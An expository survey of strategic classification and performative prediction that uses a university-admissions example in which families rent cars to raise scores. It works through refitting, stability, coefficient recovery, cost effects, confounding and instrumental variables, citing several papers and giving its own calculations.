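Suppose a family moves its car by the posted slope times its gaming ability, and ability is unrelated to the baseline. If half the families have an ability of 1 and half 0.25, the university posts slopes of 1, 0.877, 0.902 and 0.897 in successive years and settles at 0.898. If instead half have an ability of 6 and half can't game at all, then at a slope of 1 the differences due to gaming are much larger than the differences between students, and the next fit gives the car a slope of only 0.1. Families game much less at that slope, so the car becomes informative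 again and the next slope is 0.92. The university eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. If it posted a slope of 0.40, the next fit would also give 0.40, but refitting on the latest year never reaches that slope (own calculation, using Frankel and Kartik's formula).

Björkegren and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind using a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates artificial people at random and measures how a rule performs on them. Three features predicted the outcome. The first had a true coefficient of 3, against 0.1 for each of the others, and was also the easiest to change. People with more than 0.2 on the first feature, which averaged 0, had ten times the gaming ability of everyone else. Changing a feature never changed the outcome, so people could game all three.

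The least-squares rule had an average squared loss of 0.27 on people who didn't respond to it and 3,961 on people who did. The rule gave the first feature a weight of about 3, and people with high ability raised that feature by about 31 times its normal spread, which added about 93 to their scores (own calculation). Posting the true coefficients reduced the loss only to 3,745. A learner who knows how baseline features relate to outcomes can still predict badly if agents can change those features without changing the outcome.

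They then let the learner refit, either on the records from all earlier rounds or on those from the latest round alone:

| Rule | Loss under gaming, all earlier rounds used | Loss under gaming, latest round only |
|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 3,961 | 3,961 |
| 1st refit | 626 | 626 |
| 2nd refit | 8.4 | 4,332 |
| 3rd refit | 4.4 | 619 |
| 100th refit | 2.1 | not reported |
| 1,000th refit | 1.96 | 11,612 |
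| 1,001st refit | not reported | 565 |

The first refit cut the weight on the first feature from 3.04 to 0.06, but it put weights of 2.09 and −1.68 on the other two. Hardly anyone had gamed those features yet, so they still looked reliable in the records. People changed them once the new rule rewarded doing so, and gaming still added about 39 to the score of a person with high ability. Predicting the average outcome for everyone would have had a loss of about 10, so the university would have been better off without a model until the second refit (own calculation).

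When the learner was refitted on all the earlier records, its data included gaming of every feature by the second refit, and the loss fell quickly. When it was refitted on only the latest records, it lost the evidence of earlier gaming. After each round in which people barely changed the first feature, that feature looked reliable again, and the learner restored its weight. These swings had grown wider by the thousandth refit.

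The pooled fit improved very slowly after the third round, and the car example suggests why. In the version that alternated between 0.87 and 0.13, the university could instead pool all its years, including the ungamed one, with a separate intercept for each. Its slopes would then be 1, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.29, and would keep rising slowly towards 0.40 (own calculation). The rise is slow because the year of heavy gaming stays in the records, and its influence fades only as more years accumulate.

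Björkegren and colleagues point out that the learner would have to announce more than a thousand rules, and see how people respond to each, to get close to equilibrium. Even then, its loss of 1.96 was about seven times the loss without gaming. They chose the simulation to show how standard methods can fail, and the tenfold difference in gaming ability makes the losses so large. The car example shows the same qualitative result with less extreme numbers. Even three refits would be slow for a university. If a degree takes three years and each refit has to wait for a new cohort's results, the third refit comes at least nine years after the first rule (own calculation).

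### When refitting settles on a rule

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions under which refitting converges. It calls a prediction *performative* if the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Gaming fits this framework because each posted rule leads to its own distribution of features and outcomes.

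A rule is *performatively stable* if refitting on the data it produces gives the same rule back. The slope of 0.40 in the car example is stable in this sense. Perdomo and colleagues study a learner that refits on the latest round only and has unlimited data in each round. Their convergence theorem uses three quantities:

- *Sensitivity* (ε) limits how strongly people respond. If two rules are a distance d apart, the data they produce may differ by at most εd. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.
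- *Strong convexity* (γ) requires the loss to curve upwards by at least γ in every direction as the coefficients change, like the inside of a bowl. The best coefficients for any given data are then unique and well defined.
- *Joint smoothness* (written L here, because β stands for coefficients) limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the coefficients or the data change a little.

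Perdomo and colleagues prove that if any two rules are each refitted on the data they produce, the distance between the refitted rules is at most εL/γ times the distance between the original ones. If that ratio is below 1, each refit brings any starting rule closer to a single stable rule. At a ratio of 0.5, the remaining distance at least halves with each refit, so seven refits remove more than 99 per cent of the initial distance (own calculation). *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains that, intuitively, the learner's gain from refitting on fixed data has to outweigh the shift in the data that the new rule then causes.

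In Perdomo and colleagues' application to credit scoring, applicants have quadratic manipulation costs, and ε is 1/c, where c is the cost number. The condition ε < γ/L therefore means that c must be greater than L/γ, so refitting is safe when features are costly enough to change. If costs differ between features, the feature with the lowest cost determines the sensitivity ε.

The university example breaks the conditions in two ways. Before gaming, the loss doesn't curve along the line of tied rules, so it isn't strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues note that a learner can restore the curvature by adding a penalty on large coefficients, though this also changes the rule it settles on. With fixed prices, the sensitivity condition fails too. Applicants study under (0.91, 0.09) but rent cars under (0.909, 0.091), so the car feature differs by a full unit between the two rules. Rules even closer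 together on either side of the switching point produce the same jump, so no finite ε satisfies the condition (own calculation). Bechavod and colleagues, whose agents face fixed prices, therefore need different assumptions for their results on refitting.

When behaviour jumps suddenly, there may be no stable rule. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the learner predicts the same number between 0 and 1 for everyone. If the number is at least one half, every outcome is 0, and otherwise every outcome is 1. A learner that keeps refitting therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses that refitting can quickly become unstable when a small change in the rule can make the data jump.

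For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which refitting never converges because that condition fails. In one, the loss is convex and smooth but has no curvature, and refitting alternates between 1 and −1 however weakly people respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated refitting is not guaranteed to converge when a condition fails. It may still converge in a particular case, and the condition can be much stricter than necessary.

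Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation illustrates how strict the theorem's condition is. It used records of 18,357 people with ten features, three of which, including the number of open credit lines, applicants could change. Refitting converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. With the penalty used there, the theorem applies only if ε is below about 0.02, which means that a coefficient of 1 can move a feature by no more than about 2 per cent of its normal spread (own calculation). Only the smallest ε they tried, 0.01, met this condition. They also tested a learner that takes one small step towards the best fit each round. None of their settings met the stricter condition for that method, but it also converged when responses were weak.

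With limited data, Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee only that the learner gets close to the stable rule. This guarantee requires the ratio to be below one half, and the number of records needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. They also assume that the same rule always produces the same data. That would be false if families learned from older siblings how to game, because posting last year's rule again would lead to more gaming than before.

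Using older rounds helps in theory as well as in Björkegren and colleagues' simulation. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study learners that fit on a mixture of past rounds. Pooling rounds does not change which rules are stable, but it affects whether and how fast the learner reaches one. They use a somewhat different measure of how far the data shift, and a ratio that plays the same role as εL/γ. Refitting on the latest round alone can fail to converge when this ratio exceeds 1. With an equal mixture of the last two rounds, and under some further conditions, they prove convergence for ratios up to about 1.155.

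That extension is small compared with the difference between the two columns of the simulation table. In their credit-scoring experiment, using two past rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in the model's loss caused by applicants' responses. Longer histories helped further, but by less each time. They also prove that, in the hardest cases of Perdomo and colleagues' setting, no mixture of past rounds can reduce the error at each refit to less than εL/(2γ) of its previous value.

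### A stable rule need not be the best one

A stable rule is the best fit to the data it produces. Another rule would produce different data, and might predict them better than the stable rule predicts its own. Perdomo and colleagues call the rule with the lowest error on its own data *performatively optimal*, and use a coin-toss example to show that it can differ from the stable rule.

Each coin carries a mark x of either 1 or −1. The learner's predicted chance of heads is ½ + β̂x, and the true chance is ½ + μx + εβ̂x, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. The stable coefficient, which makes the predicted and true chances equal, is μ/(1 − ε). The optimal coefficient, which minimizes expected squared error, is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The optimal rule slightly exaggerates how lopsided the coins are, but it also makes them more lopsided and so easier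 to predict. Its expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable rule (own calculation).

When agents game a feature, the best weight on it is usually lower than the stable weight, because putting more weight on the feature makes it less informative. Frankel and Kartik work out a case in which baseline and gaming ability are unrelated and have equal variance. A learner that ignores gaming gives the feature a weight of 1, while the stable weight is about 0.68 and the best is about 0.59. If the learner sets the intercept correctly, the average squared error is 0.32 at the stable weight and 0.29 at the best one. The error is 1 if the learner ignores the feature or keeps the weight at 1 (own calculation from their formula). Most of the improvement here comes from reaching the stable weight.

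They explain that the stable rule already fits its own data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the feature more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss in fit. But refitting undoes this improvement. If the learner posts a weight of 0.59 and then reruns the regression, it gets a slope of about 0.74. To keep the better rule, the learner has to commit to a lower weight than its latest data seem to justify. Choosing that weight in advance requires an estimate of how people will respond.

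Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal rules is at most proportional to ε/γ, so the two are close when people respond weakly. A learner therefore loses little by settling for a stable rule when gaming is hard. Finding the optimal rule directly is harder because the error may not be bowl-shaped once it includes people's responses, even when all the conditions for convergence hold. A step-by-step search can then stop at a rule that isn't optimal.

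Competition may also keep a single learner from choosing the better rule. Frankel and Kartik note that when many banks use the same credit information, a bank that underuses it is at a disadvantage. Its restraint would hardly reduce gaming, because borrowers respond to what all the banks reward. They therefore expect a competitive market to settle on the stable rule, and suggest that moving to a better one might take government intervention or collusion among banks.

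## Which features can the learner recover, and how do costs decide it?

A learner that only wants accurate predictions can stop at a stable rule, even one that leads every family to rent a car. Recovery is stricter because it requires estimating the true coefficients. Shavit and colleagues give two reasons to recover them. A rule with the true coefficients still predicts well when the distribution of features changes unexpectedly, and knowing what causes the outcome helps the learner design other interventions. For example, the university might use that knowledge to decide whether to pay for tutoring.

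Gamed records can supply this knowledge. How much they supply depends on which features agents change and how far, and costs govern both.

### What a set of records can settle

Suppose the university has a large archive of students who never gamed, and then a year of applicants who each rented one unit of car. In the archive, students with 0.4 on both features have an average outcome of 0.4. In the new year, students with 0.4 on grades and 1.4 on the car also average 0.4. The extra unit of car did not change the average outcome, so the car's coefficient is 0. The two coefficients add up to 1 in the archive, so the coefficient of grades is 1 (own calculation).

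The same arithmetic works for any number of features. Each record gives the learner one noisy value of the sum of β\*(k)x(k). The learner can scale, add and subtract records to work out the value for any combination of them, and the set of all such combinations is called the *span* of the records. The coefficient of feature k is the effect of moving feature k by one unit while every other feature stays fixed, a movement called the feature's *axis*. The learner can recover the coefficient with enough data if the axis lies in the span of the baseline variation and the changes agents make. Otherwise, no amount of similar data will help.

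In the university example, grades and cars rise together, so baseline variation runs along (1, 1). Renting a car adds variation along (0, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) from (1, 1) gives (1, 0), the axis for grades. The university therefore learns the effect of grades from applicants who changed only their cars.

The example shows that a learner can sometimes judge a feature that nobody has modified. Bechavod and colleagues remark that a learner cannot hope to do this, which is too strong in general. In their Appendix A, they prove the error bound for the whole span of baseline variation and modified features, which includes grades here even if no applicant studies for the score.

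The remark holds when the axis lies outside the span. Suppose the university also records music lessons, and all three features are equal at baseline. If applicants change only their cars, the university learns the car's coefficient and the sum of the coefficients on grades and music, but it can't separate those two. If applicants also changed either grades or music, it could recover both coefficients (own calculation).

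An intercept makes the requirement stricter, because a learner that has to estimate one can use only differences between records. This is why the rules (α, 1 − α) remained tied when the university refitted on a single year in which every family rented the same amount of car. Data from the archive, or from some applicants who ignored the rule, would have broken the tie. Bechavod and colleagues' model has no intercept, because features are measured from a known average, so even a shift that is the same for everybody carries information.

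### How fast the estimates improve

Bechavod and colleagues call each batch of n agents that arrives between two refits an *epoch*. Each refit uses the records from all epochs so far.

Let D be the set of features that at least one agent has changed by the end of a given epoch. Their Theorem 4.1 holds for any least-squares solution the learner might choose. With a numerical factor inside the logarithm left out, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

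√(sum over k in D of (β̂(k) − β\*(k))²) ≤ K√(dτ log(d/δ)) / (λn).

The left-hand side is the combined error in the coefficients of the changed features. On the right:

- d is the number of features, and τ is the number of agents seen so far, which is n times the number of epochs.
- δ is the chance of failure that the learner accepts.
- K and λ are positive constants that depend on the noise in the outcomes, the agents' costs and budgets, and the baseline variation.

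The theorem also requires n to be large enough, roughly in comparison with √τ.

The error in a least-squares fit comes from dividing accumulated noise by accumulated variation in the features. Random errors partly cancel, so the noise grows with √τ. The variation in a changed feature depends on how many agents changed it, and the theorem must cover the case where agents changed a feature in only one epoch. All agents in that epoch faced the same rule. If changing feature k gave a share π of them the largest gain per unit of cost, about πn agents moved it by B/c(k), which adds about πn(B/c(k))² to the variation. This is why the denominator contains n rather than τ, and why λ in the proof depends on the smallest value of π(B/c)².

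Long epochs therefore give a much better guarantee than short ones. For 40,000 agents, √τ/n is 0.02 with four epochs of 10,000 and 0.2 with forty epochs of 1,000. If n grows in proportion to τ, the bound falls as 1/√τ, the usual rate for least squares, so halving it takes four times as many agents. If n stays fixed as the number of epochs grows, the bound gets worse (own calculation). It does so because the proof is conservative, since extra valid records don't ordinarily make a least-squares estimate less precise.

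The theorem covers only features that somebody changes. Whether anybody changes a given feature depends on the rule, and when several rules tie, the learner's choice among them can leave a feature unchanged forever.

### How a feature can escape notice

So far, the university has broken ties by choosing the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, known as the *minimum-norm* solution. This works with two features. The university posts (0.5, 0.5), applicants rent cars, and the next fit is close to (1, 0). But Bechavod and colleagues give an example with three features in which the minimum-norm solution never leads agents to explore feature 2.

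The university can have the same problem. Let feature 3 be hours spent on a preparatory summer course, which does help at university. It has a true coefficient of 1, costs 1 per unit, and varies independently of grades and cars at baseline. The university can then learn from the archive that the third coefficient is 1 and that the first two add up to 1, and the minimum-norm rule is (0.5, 0.5, 1). A unit of budget raises the score by 0.05 through grades, 0.5 through the car and 1 through the course, so everyone takes the course.

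The new records add variation only in feature 3, which already varied independently of the others. They don't help the university separate the effect of cars from that of grades, so it fits the same rule every year and never learns that the car is worthless (own calculation).

If the course cost 3 per unit instead, a unit of budget spent on it would add only 0.33 points, so applicants would rent cars and the next fit would correct the rule. In general, because agents best respond to the rule, the learner stops exploring and gets stuck when some feature whose coefficient it already knows gives every agent more points per unit of budget than any feature it is still unsure about. A feature that is cheap to change and truly valuable can therefore keep the learner from discovering that another feature is only a proxy.

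This false belief is harmless as long as nobody acts on it. Every applicant still has equal grades and car values, so the predictions are right, and applicants spend their money on something that helps them. The belief becomes harmful when prices change. If a new rental service cut the cost of a unit of car to 0.4, the car would yield 1.25 points per unit of budget. Each family would rent 2.5 units, and the university would overestimate each applicant by 1.25 until its next fit corrected the coefficient (own calculation).

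### Putting weight where the data are silent

Bechavod and colleagues' Algorithm 2 avoids the trap by breaking ties differently. At the end of each epoch, the learner computes the least-squares rule within the span of all the features it has recorded. If the span is missing some direction, the learner picks a vector v of length 1 at right angles to the span and posts the least-squares rule plus αv, where α is positive.

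The vector v is at right angles to every past record, so adding αv to the rule changes no past score and leaves the fit to past data the same. It changes scores only for agents who move in a new direction, and a large α makes such a move worthwhile. Each exploratory epoch adds at least one dimension to the span of the records, so d epochs are enough to cover all d features.

For the university with the summer course, v can be (−1, 1, 0)/√2 or its negative. With the first choice and α = 2.2, the posted rule is about (−1.06, 2.06, 1). A unit of budget now adds 2.06 points if spent on the car and 1 if spent on the course, so applicants rent cars, and the next fit gives (1, 0, 1). With the negative of v, the car's weight is about −1.06, so applicants gain most by arriving in a worse car, and their response is just as informative.

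The smallest α that works for both signs is just above 2.12. If the course cost only 0.1 per unit, it would yield 10 points per unit of budget, and α would have to exceed about 14.8 (own calculation).

The required α depends on costs. Let k be a feature on which v puts weight and j one whose coefficient the learner already knows. To draw agents away from j, the weight on k must be more than c(k)/c(j) times the weight on j. The exploratory part of the weight on k may have the opposite sign to the least-squares part, so it must be large enough to overcome that too. So α|v(k)| must exceed the least-squares weight on k plus c(k)/c(j) times the weight on j. In Appendix B of their paper, Bechavod and colleagues scale α by a factor γ and require γ − 1 to be at least the cost ratio c(k)/c(j). A learner can apply this without knowing the exact costs, but it needs an upper limit on how unequal they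 are.

Their Theorem 5.2 extends the guarantee to all d coefficients if α is large enough and n meets the same kind of condition. After at least d epochs and a total of T agents, the combined error is at most K√(dT log(d/δ))/(λn), again omitting a numerical factor inside the logarithm. If the learner uses exactly d epochs, n is T/d and the bound becomes Kd^(3/2)√(log(d/δ)/T)/λ, which falls as 1/√T for a fixed number of features.

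The university makes bad decisions for an epoch while it explores. Under the rule (−1.06, 2.06, 1), it overestimates every applicant who rents a unit of car by 2.06, four times the error it made under (0.5, 0.5). It also subtracts points for good grades. When costs are more unequal, the exploratory weights have to be larger, and these errors grow with them (own calculation).

### What an expensive feature costs the learner

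A high cost makes a feature hard to learn about for two reasons. Agents change the feature only if the rule gives it a large weight, and even then they change it by only B/c(k). A smaller change has a smaller effect on the outcome, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

Suppose outcomes have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the university wants to estimate a coefficient with a standard error of 0.05. Assume its archive is large enough for it to predict what each agent's outcome would have been without the change. If m agents each move the feature by B/c, the standard error is 0.5c/(B√m). With a budget of B = 1, the university needs m = 100c² agents to reach its target. The table compares features of different cost with an alternative that costs 1 per unit, when the two weights add to 1.

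| Cost per unit | Weight needed before agents choose the feature | Movement per agent | Agents who must invest in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The last column counts only agents who change the feature in question. If one applicant in fifty studies, the university needs 500,000 applicants to get 10,000 who study (own calculation).

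In Theorem 4.1, λ shrinks with the square of the cost and the error bound divides by λ, so with K unchanged, the number of agents needed to guarantee a given error grows with the fourth power of the cost. The direct calculation gives slower growth because an agent who moves a feature less also adds less noise to the estimate in that direction, which the general bound does not take into account (own calculation).

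The university can avoid most of this expense because grades and cars are correlated at baseline. Its archive fixes the sum of their coefficients, so estimating either one also gives an estimate of the other, with the same standard error. A hundred families who rent cars are therefore as informative about the value of grades as 10,000 applicants who study. Cheap gaming makes this year's predictions worse, but it also lets the university learn quickly.

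*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes, as much of this literature does, that causal features take more effort per unit to change than non-causal ones. If that is right, agents first change mostly features whose true coefficient is zero, so the learner identifies those features first. After each discovery, agents move to the next-easiest feature to change that still carries weight. The process can stop at the first easily changed feature whose weight is justified, as it did with the summer course. The meaningful features that are harder to change are then the most likely to stay confused with one another.

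### When agents' costs differ

Differences between agents can speed this up. Under the rule (0.5, 0.5), the family that lives far from any rental firm studies, while families in town rent cars. Both features then change within one epoch, so the university could separate them even if all applicants had started out identical. If all applicants had the same costs, the university would need a second rule to get the same variety of changes under the fixed-price model.

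Differences in how much families rent also help when the learner has to estimate an intercept. Suppose half the families rent 1 unit of car and half rent 0.25, independently of how good the students are, and the university has no ungamed records. The amount rented then has a variance of about 0.14, and with the same noise and target as before, the university can estimate the car's coefficient from about 710 applicants (own calculation). When the car was the only feature on file, the same spread in amounts made the predictions worse because the university couldn't tell a good student from a heavy renter. If it also has grades, it can subtract them from the car value and see how much each family rented.

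But differences between agents add new directions only when they change which feature an agent prefers to change. Differences in gaming ability, as Björkegren and colleagues model them, affect how much agents game but not in which direction. Under their quadratic costs, a single rule moves every feature that has weight, but in one fixed ratio, so it adds only one direction to the span however many features change. Separating several features therefore takes several rules that are not just rescaled versions of one another.

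If features always change together, the learner can't estimate their separate effects. Suppose a rental firm offers a car only with a chauffeur, the university records both, and the two also go together at baseline. The university can learn from its records that the package has no effect, but not whether the coefficients are both 0 or are 0.3 and −0.3. An error in the coefficients would show up only when somebody began to rent cars without chauffeurs (own calculation). Shavit and colleagues allow for this case by letting the effort conversion matrix M be rank-deficient, which means that agents can't change some features independently.

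### Rules designed to teach the learner

Bechavod and colleagues' learner posts its current best fit, with at most an adjustment for missing directions. Shavit and colleagues instead choose a rule for the quality of the data it will produce. Their procedure assumes that the learner can see every feature that affects the outcome, and it has four steps:

1. Post no rule and estimate Σ, the matrix of average squares and products of the baseline features.
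2. Reward one feature at a time and measure how far all the features move. This gives the matrix G = MMᵀ, which converts any rule into the changes it causes.
3. Use Σ and G to find the rule that would produce the most informative records.
4. Post that rule, collect features and outcomes, and run least squares.

The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of the features' average squares and products, computed after agents have responded, measures how informative the records are. This eigenvalue, κ, is the average squared value of the records along the direction in which they vary least. If outcome noise is at a standard scale, least squares on n records with d features has expected squared error of at most d/(nκ). When the records vary little in some direction, κ is small and the learner cannot separate the features' effects from noise.

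In the university example with quadratic costs and a baseline variance of 1, κ is 0 before gaming. If the squares of the university's weights can total at most 1, a rule that rewards only grades raises κ to 0.005, and one that rewards only cars raises it to 0.38. The university learns most from a rule that gives the car a weight of about 0.99 and grades a small negative weight, for a κ of 0.39. This rule moves applicants almost entirely along the car's axis, because grades are so much harder to change, and it is close to the worst rule the university could use for admissions. Rewarding grades alone would require nearly eighty times as many applicants as this rule for the same guarantee (own calculation).

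Shavit and colleagues' Theorem 2 requires Σ + λMMᵀ to have full rank for some number λ (unrelated to Bechavod and colleagues' constant), so that baseline variation and possible actions together reach every direction. This is the span rule applied to the actions agents could take rather than those they have taken. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a final regression on records from a single rule. In their model, all agents respond to a given rule with the same change, so one rule adds at most one direction. If three features are equal at baseline, their variation covers one direction and a single rule adds at most a second, so the third is still missing even when agents can move each feature freely. In their appendix, they state the stricter requirement that some single rule must supply whatever baseline variation doesn't cover. A learner could instead keep the outcomes from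 step 2 and pool them with the final records (own calculation).

Shavit and colleagues include a constant feature, so the learner also estimates an intercept. When all agents shift by the same amount, the intercept absorbs the shift, and the slopes are no more precise than on ungamed records. Pooling rounds fixes this problem too. Having only some agents respond also fixes it, provided that whether they respond is unrelated to unrecorded causes of the outcome. If half the applicants rent one unit of car and half ignore the rule, the university needs about 400 applicants to reach a standard error of 0.05 without any older data (own calculation).

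The designed procedure can save time because the university has to wait for outcomes only once, in step 4, whereas Bechavod and colleagues' learner needs them after every epoch. Steps 1 and 2 use only features, which the university sees on the day people apply. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy falls while the learner explores. They recommend such methods mainly where outcomes arrive soon after decisions, as with short-term creditworthiness, and not for predicting long-term professional success. They also assume new agents in every round.

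### When features affect one another

In a fuller causal model, one feature can change another. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, use PhD admissions as an example. Studying mathematics raises an applicant's research ability and also her score on the GRE, a standard admission test, while drilling for the GRE may improve only the score. Their learner doesn't know which features affect which, so it posts a sequence of rules and tries to infer the whole causal graph from how agents respond.

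Whether the learner can recover the graph depends on the shape of the costs. If the first small change to a feature costs almost nothing, as with quadratic costs, agents always change a feature directly, at least a little, when it is the only one rewarded. Yan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, their first algorithm recovers the graph by posting n rules for n features, each rewarding a different one. The algorithm assumes that the learner knows which variables are directly linked, but not in which direction, and that no hidden cause affects two of them. To find the direction of a link, it compares records collected while a feature is rewarded with ungamed records. For example, if mathematics affects the GRE score, the score still depends on mathematics in the same way after agents study more. If the score affected mathematics instead, the extra study would change the relation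 between them.

With constant unit costs, agents rewarded for a feature may never change it directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit of mathematics and a unit of GRE drill cost the same, but mathematics raises the GRE score by 2 and drill raises it by 1. An applicant rewarded for her score will only study mathematics. To see the effect of drill, the learner could post a rule that rewards the GRE score minus twice the mathematics feature. Studying mathematics then gains her nothing, so she drills. Yan and colleagues' third algorithm uses rules of this form. It handles linear and quadratic costs when effects are additive, and needs at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds.

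If agents cannot change some features, the learner may be unable to recover the causal graph. Yan and colleagues show that with linear effects and linear costs, the learner can still find the best available compromises between accuracy and improvement. Their second algorithm starts by rewarding and then penalising one feature, and averages the two results to find the baseline. Each new pair of rules is at right angles to all the shifts seen so far, so repeating an old change brings an agent no reward. If agents can change k features, they can produce at most 2k different distributions, one for raising and one for lowering each feature. Once the learner has seen them all, it can compare the rules that lead to each without knowing the causal graph. Failing to recover a feature's coefficient therefore need not prevent good decisions, as long as agents really cannot change that feature.

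The span rule doesn't detect when the outcome itself affects a feature. A recommendation letter, for example, reflects research ability but doesn't create it. Suppose a letter's strength equals ability plus noise, each with variance 1, and half the applicants add one unit by flattering their referees. Least squares gives letters a slope of 0.5 before the flattery and 0.44 after, although improving a letter has no effect on ability (own calculation). The letter's axis lies in the span, but more gamed data would not bring the slope to zero. Bechavod and colleagues' model excludes such features by requiring the noise in the outcome to be unrelated to the features.

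### What recovery requires of the data

Forgery can make the learner draw exactly the wrong conclusion. Suppose applicants forge one unit of grades instead of renting a car. A student with 0.4 on both features then shows 1.4 on grades and 0.4 on the car, but her expected outcome is still 0.4. The university compares her with the archive and concludes that grades have a coefficient of 0. Because the two coefficients add up to 1, it then gives the car a coefficient of 1 (own calculation). More data of the same kind would only make it more confident. The theorems assume that the changes are real, and the learner usually has to establish this with evidence from outside the regression, for example by checking transcripts with schools.

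The learner also has to see outcomes, and a university sees them only for students it admits. If it selects on recorded features alone and the linear model is correct, the fit on admitted students remains unbiased, but it uses fewer records. If an admissions office spots applicants with rented cars and rejects them, it protects this year's intake but loses the records that would show how much a car matters to a student's outcome.

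Some learners don't need gaming. If baseline features already vary in every direction, ordinary least squares on old records can recover every coefficient. With a correlation of 0.9 between grades and cars, the university would need about 530 past students to estimate the car's coefficient with a standard error of 0.05. It would need about 5,000 at a correlation of 0.99 and about 50,000 at 0.999, while a hundred families who each rent a unit of car would give the same precision (own calculation). Gaming is therefore most valuable when two features almost never vary separately without it. All these figures assume that the university records every cause of success that is correlated with grades or cars. If it doesn't, the estimate is biased, and adding more records won't remove the bias.

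## What if some causes of the outcome are hidden from the learner?

Admissions records leave out much of what helps students succeed. Family background can raise an applicant's test scores and, separately, her results at college, yet the university sees little of it. Statisticians call a hidden cause that affects both a feature and the outcome a *confounder*. Even with confounders, the university can learn a good deal by varying the admissions rule it publishes, though how difficult this is again depends on how much effort applicants need to change their features.

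### Why least squares credits the wrong feature

Suppose family background is a number w with a variance of 1. Grades and the parents' car no longer have to be equal, because each is w plus its own independent variation, which also has a variance of 1. Success is grades plus w plus noise, because better-off families also support their children through the degree. The true coefficients are still 1 for grades and 0 for the car.

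With unlimited ungamed records, least squares gives grades a coefficient of 1.33 and the car 0.33 (own calculation). Both features carry information about the missing w, which raises their coefficients. For applicants who haven't gamed, no linear rule predicts better. But if a family rents a car that raises the car feature by one unit, the rule overestimates the applicant's success by 0.33.

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, give the general form of this error. They write the outcome as y = β\*·x + o, where o is the total contribution of the hidden causes. The least-squares estimate is β\* plus a term that reflects the correlation between x and o, and adding more records generally doesn't shrink this term. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) builds its model around features like the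 car here, which predict the outcome only through an unobserved variable.

Gamed records help less than they did before. If half the applicants rent one unit of car, regardless of background, the car's coefficient falls only from 0.33 to 0.29. The university also can no longer use car renters to learn the coefficient for grades. If baseline features are equal again, and background adds another half point of success for each point of grades, the archive implies that the two coefficients add up to 1.5. Car renters show that the car's coefficient is 0, so the university concludes that grades have a coefficient of 1.5 (own calculation). It is right about the car, but its coefficient for grades is 0.5 too high because it includes the effect of family background.

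### Is designing for improvement a causal problem?

Miller and colleagues prove that a learner can't avoid causal questions by aiming only for rules that make people improve. Their argument uses causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. They consider a learner who knows which pairs of variables are directly linked but not which way the arrows point.

A learner often can't tell from records alone which variable causes which. For example, suppose two normally distributed variables, A and B, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. If A causes B, raising A by one unit raises B by half a unit, but if B causes A, raising A doesn't change B. Both cases produce the same distribution of records (own calculation).

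Now imagine a procedure that takes the distribution of records and the agents' costs, and returns a rule that induces improvement whenever one exists. If none exists, it reports failure. Miller and colleagues show how to read the arrows off its answers:

1. Pick a linked pair, A and B, and treat B as the outcome.
2. Set the costs so that changing A is free and changing anything else costs more than any score could repay.
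3. Run the procedure. If A causes B, some rule can raise B by getting agents to change A, so the procedure returns one. If B causes A, changing A leaves B where it was, so the procedure reports failure.
4. Repeat for every linked pair.

One run per link orients the whole graph, so designing rules for improvement is at least as hard as orienting a causal graph. The proof makes the mild assumption that wherever an arrow exists, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. It also assumes that no hidden cause affects two variables at once, so confounding would make the problem harder still.

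They prove a similar result about costs. Several earlier papers assume that actions which raise the outcome more also cost more, and that actions which don't raise it are free. A learner that could construct such a cost function from data could also identify the causes, by checking which single-feature changes have a positive cost, because under that assumption changing a proxy costs nothing.

Miller and colleagues say that these "are not hardness results per se", since causal inference is impossible only for a learner limited to certain kinds of data. They mention that active intervention can show which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Shavit and colleagues build on this point in their reply, where the learner posts a new rule and observes how agents respond instead of predicting the response from old records. Each posted rule is an intervention on the features, so comparing the results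 under different rules shows how the features affect the outcome. The two papers are compatible. The theorem rules out finding good incentives from passive records without causal knowledge, and the reply describes a way to obtain that knowledge, though the learner has to experiment on real applicants.

### Using the posted rule as an instrument

The university needs a change in the features that is unrelated to family background. Harris and colleagues observe that the posted rule can produce one. Econometricians call a variable that changes the features in this way an *instrument*. In their model, the university admits applicants on a rolling basis and may post a different rule for each. An applicant can't change her background, which fixes her baseline features, how effectively her effort changes them, and her hidden contribution o. She responds to the rule under a quadratic penalty on effort.

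A valid instrument has to meet three conditions, which go by their usual names in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025):

- *Relevance*: the rule changes the features. Applicants who want a higher score see to this.
- *Exclusion*: the rule affects the outcome only through the recorded features. Reading a rule doesn't make anyone a better student unless she acts on it.
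- *Independence*: the rule is unrelated to applicants' backgrounds. The university can ensure this by drawing rules at random.

Suppose the university randomly divides its applicants into three large groups and shows each group a different rule. The cost of changing a feature is quadratic, with cost numbers of 10 for grades and 1 for the car. Random assignment makes average family background the same in every group, so the table leaves it out.

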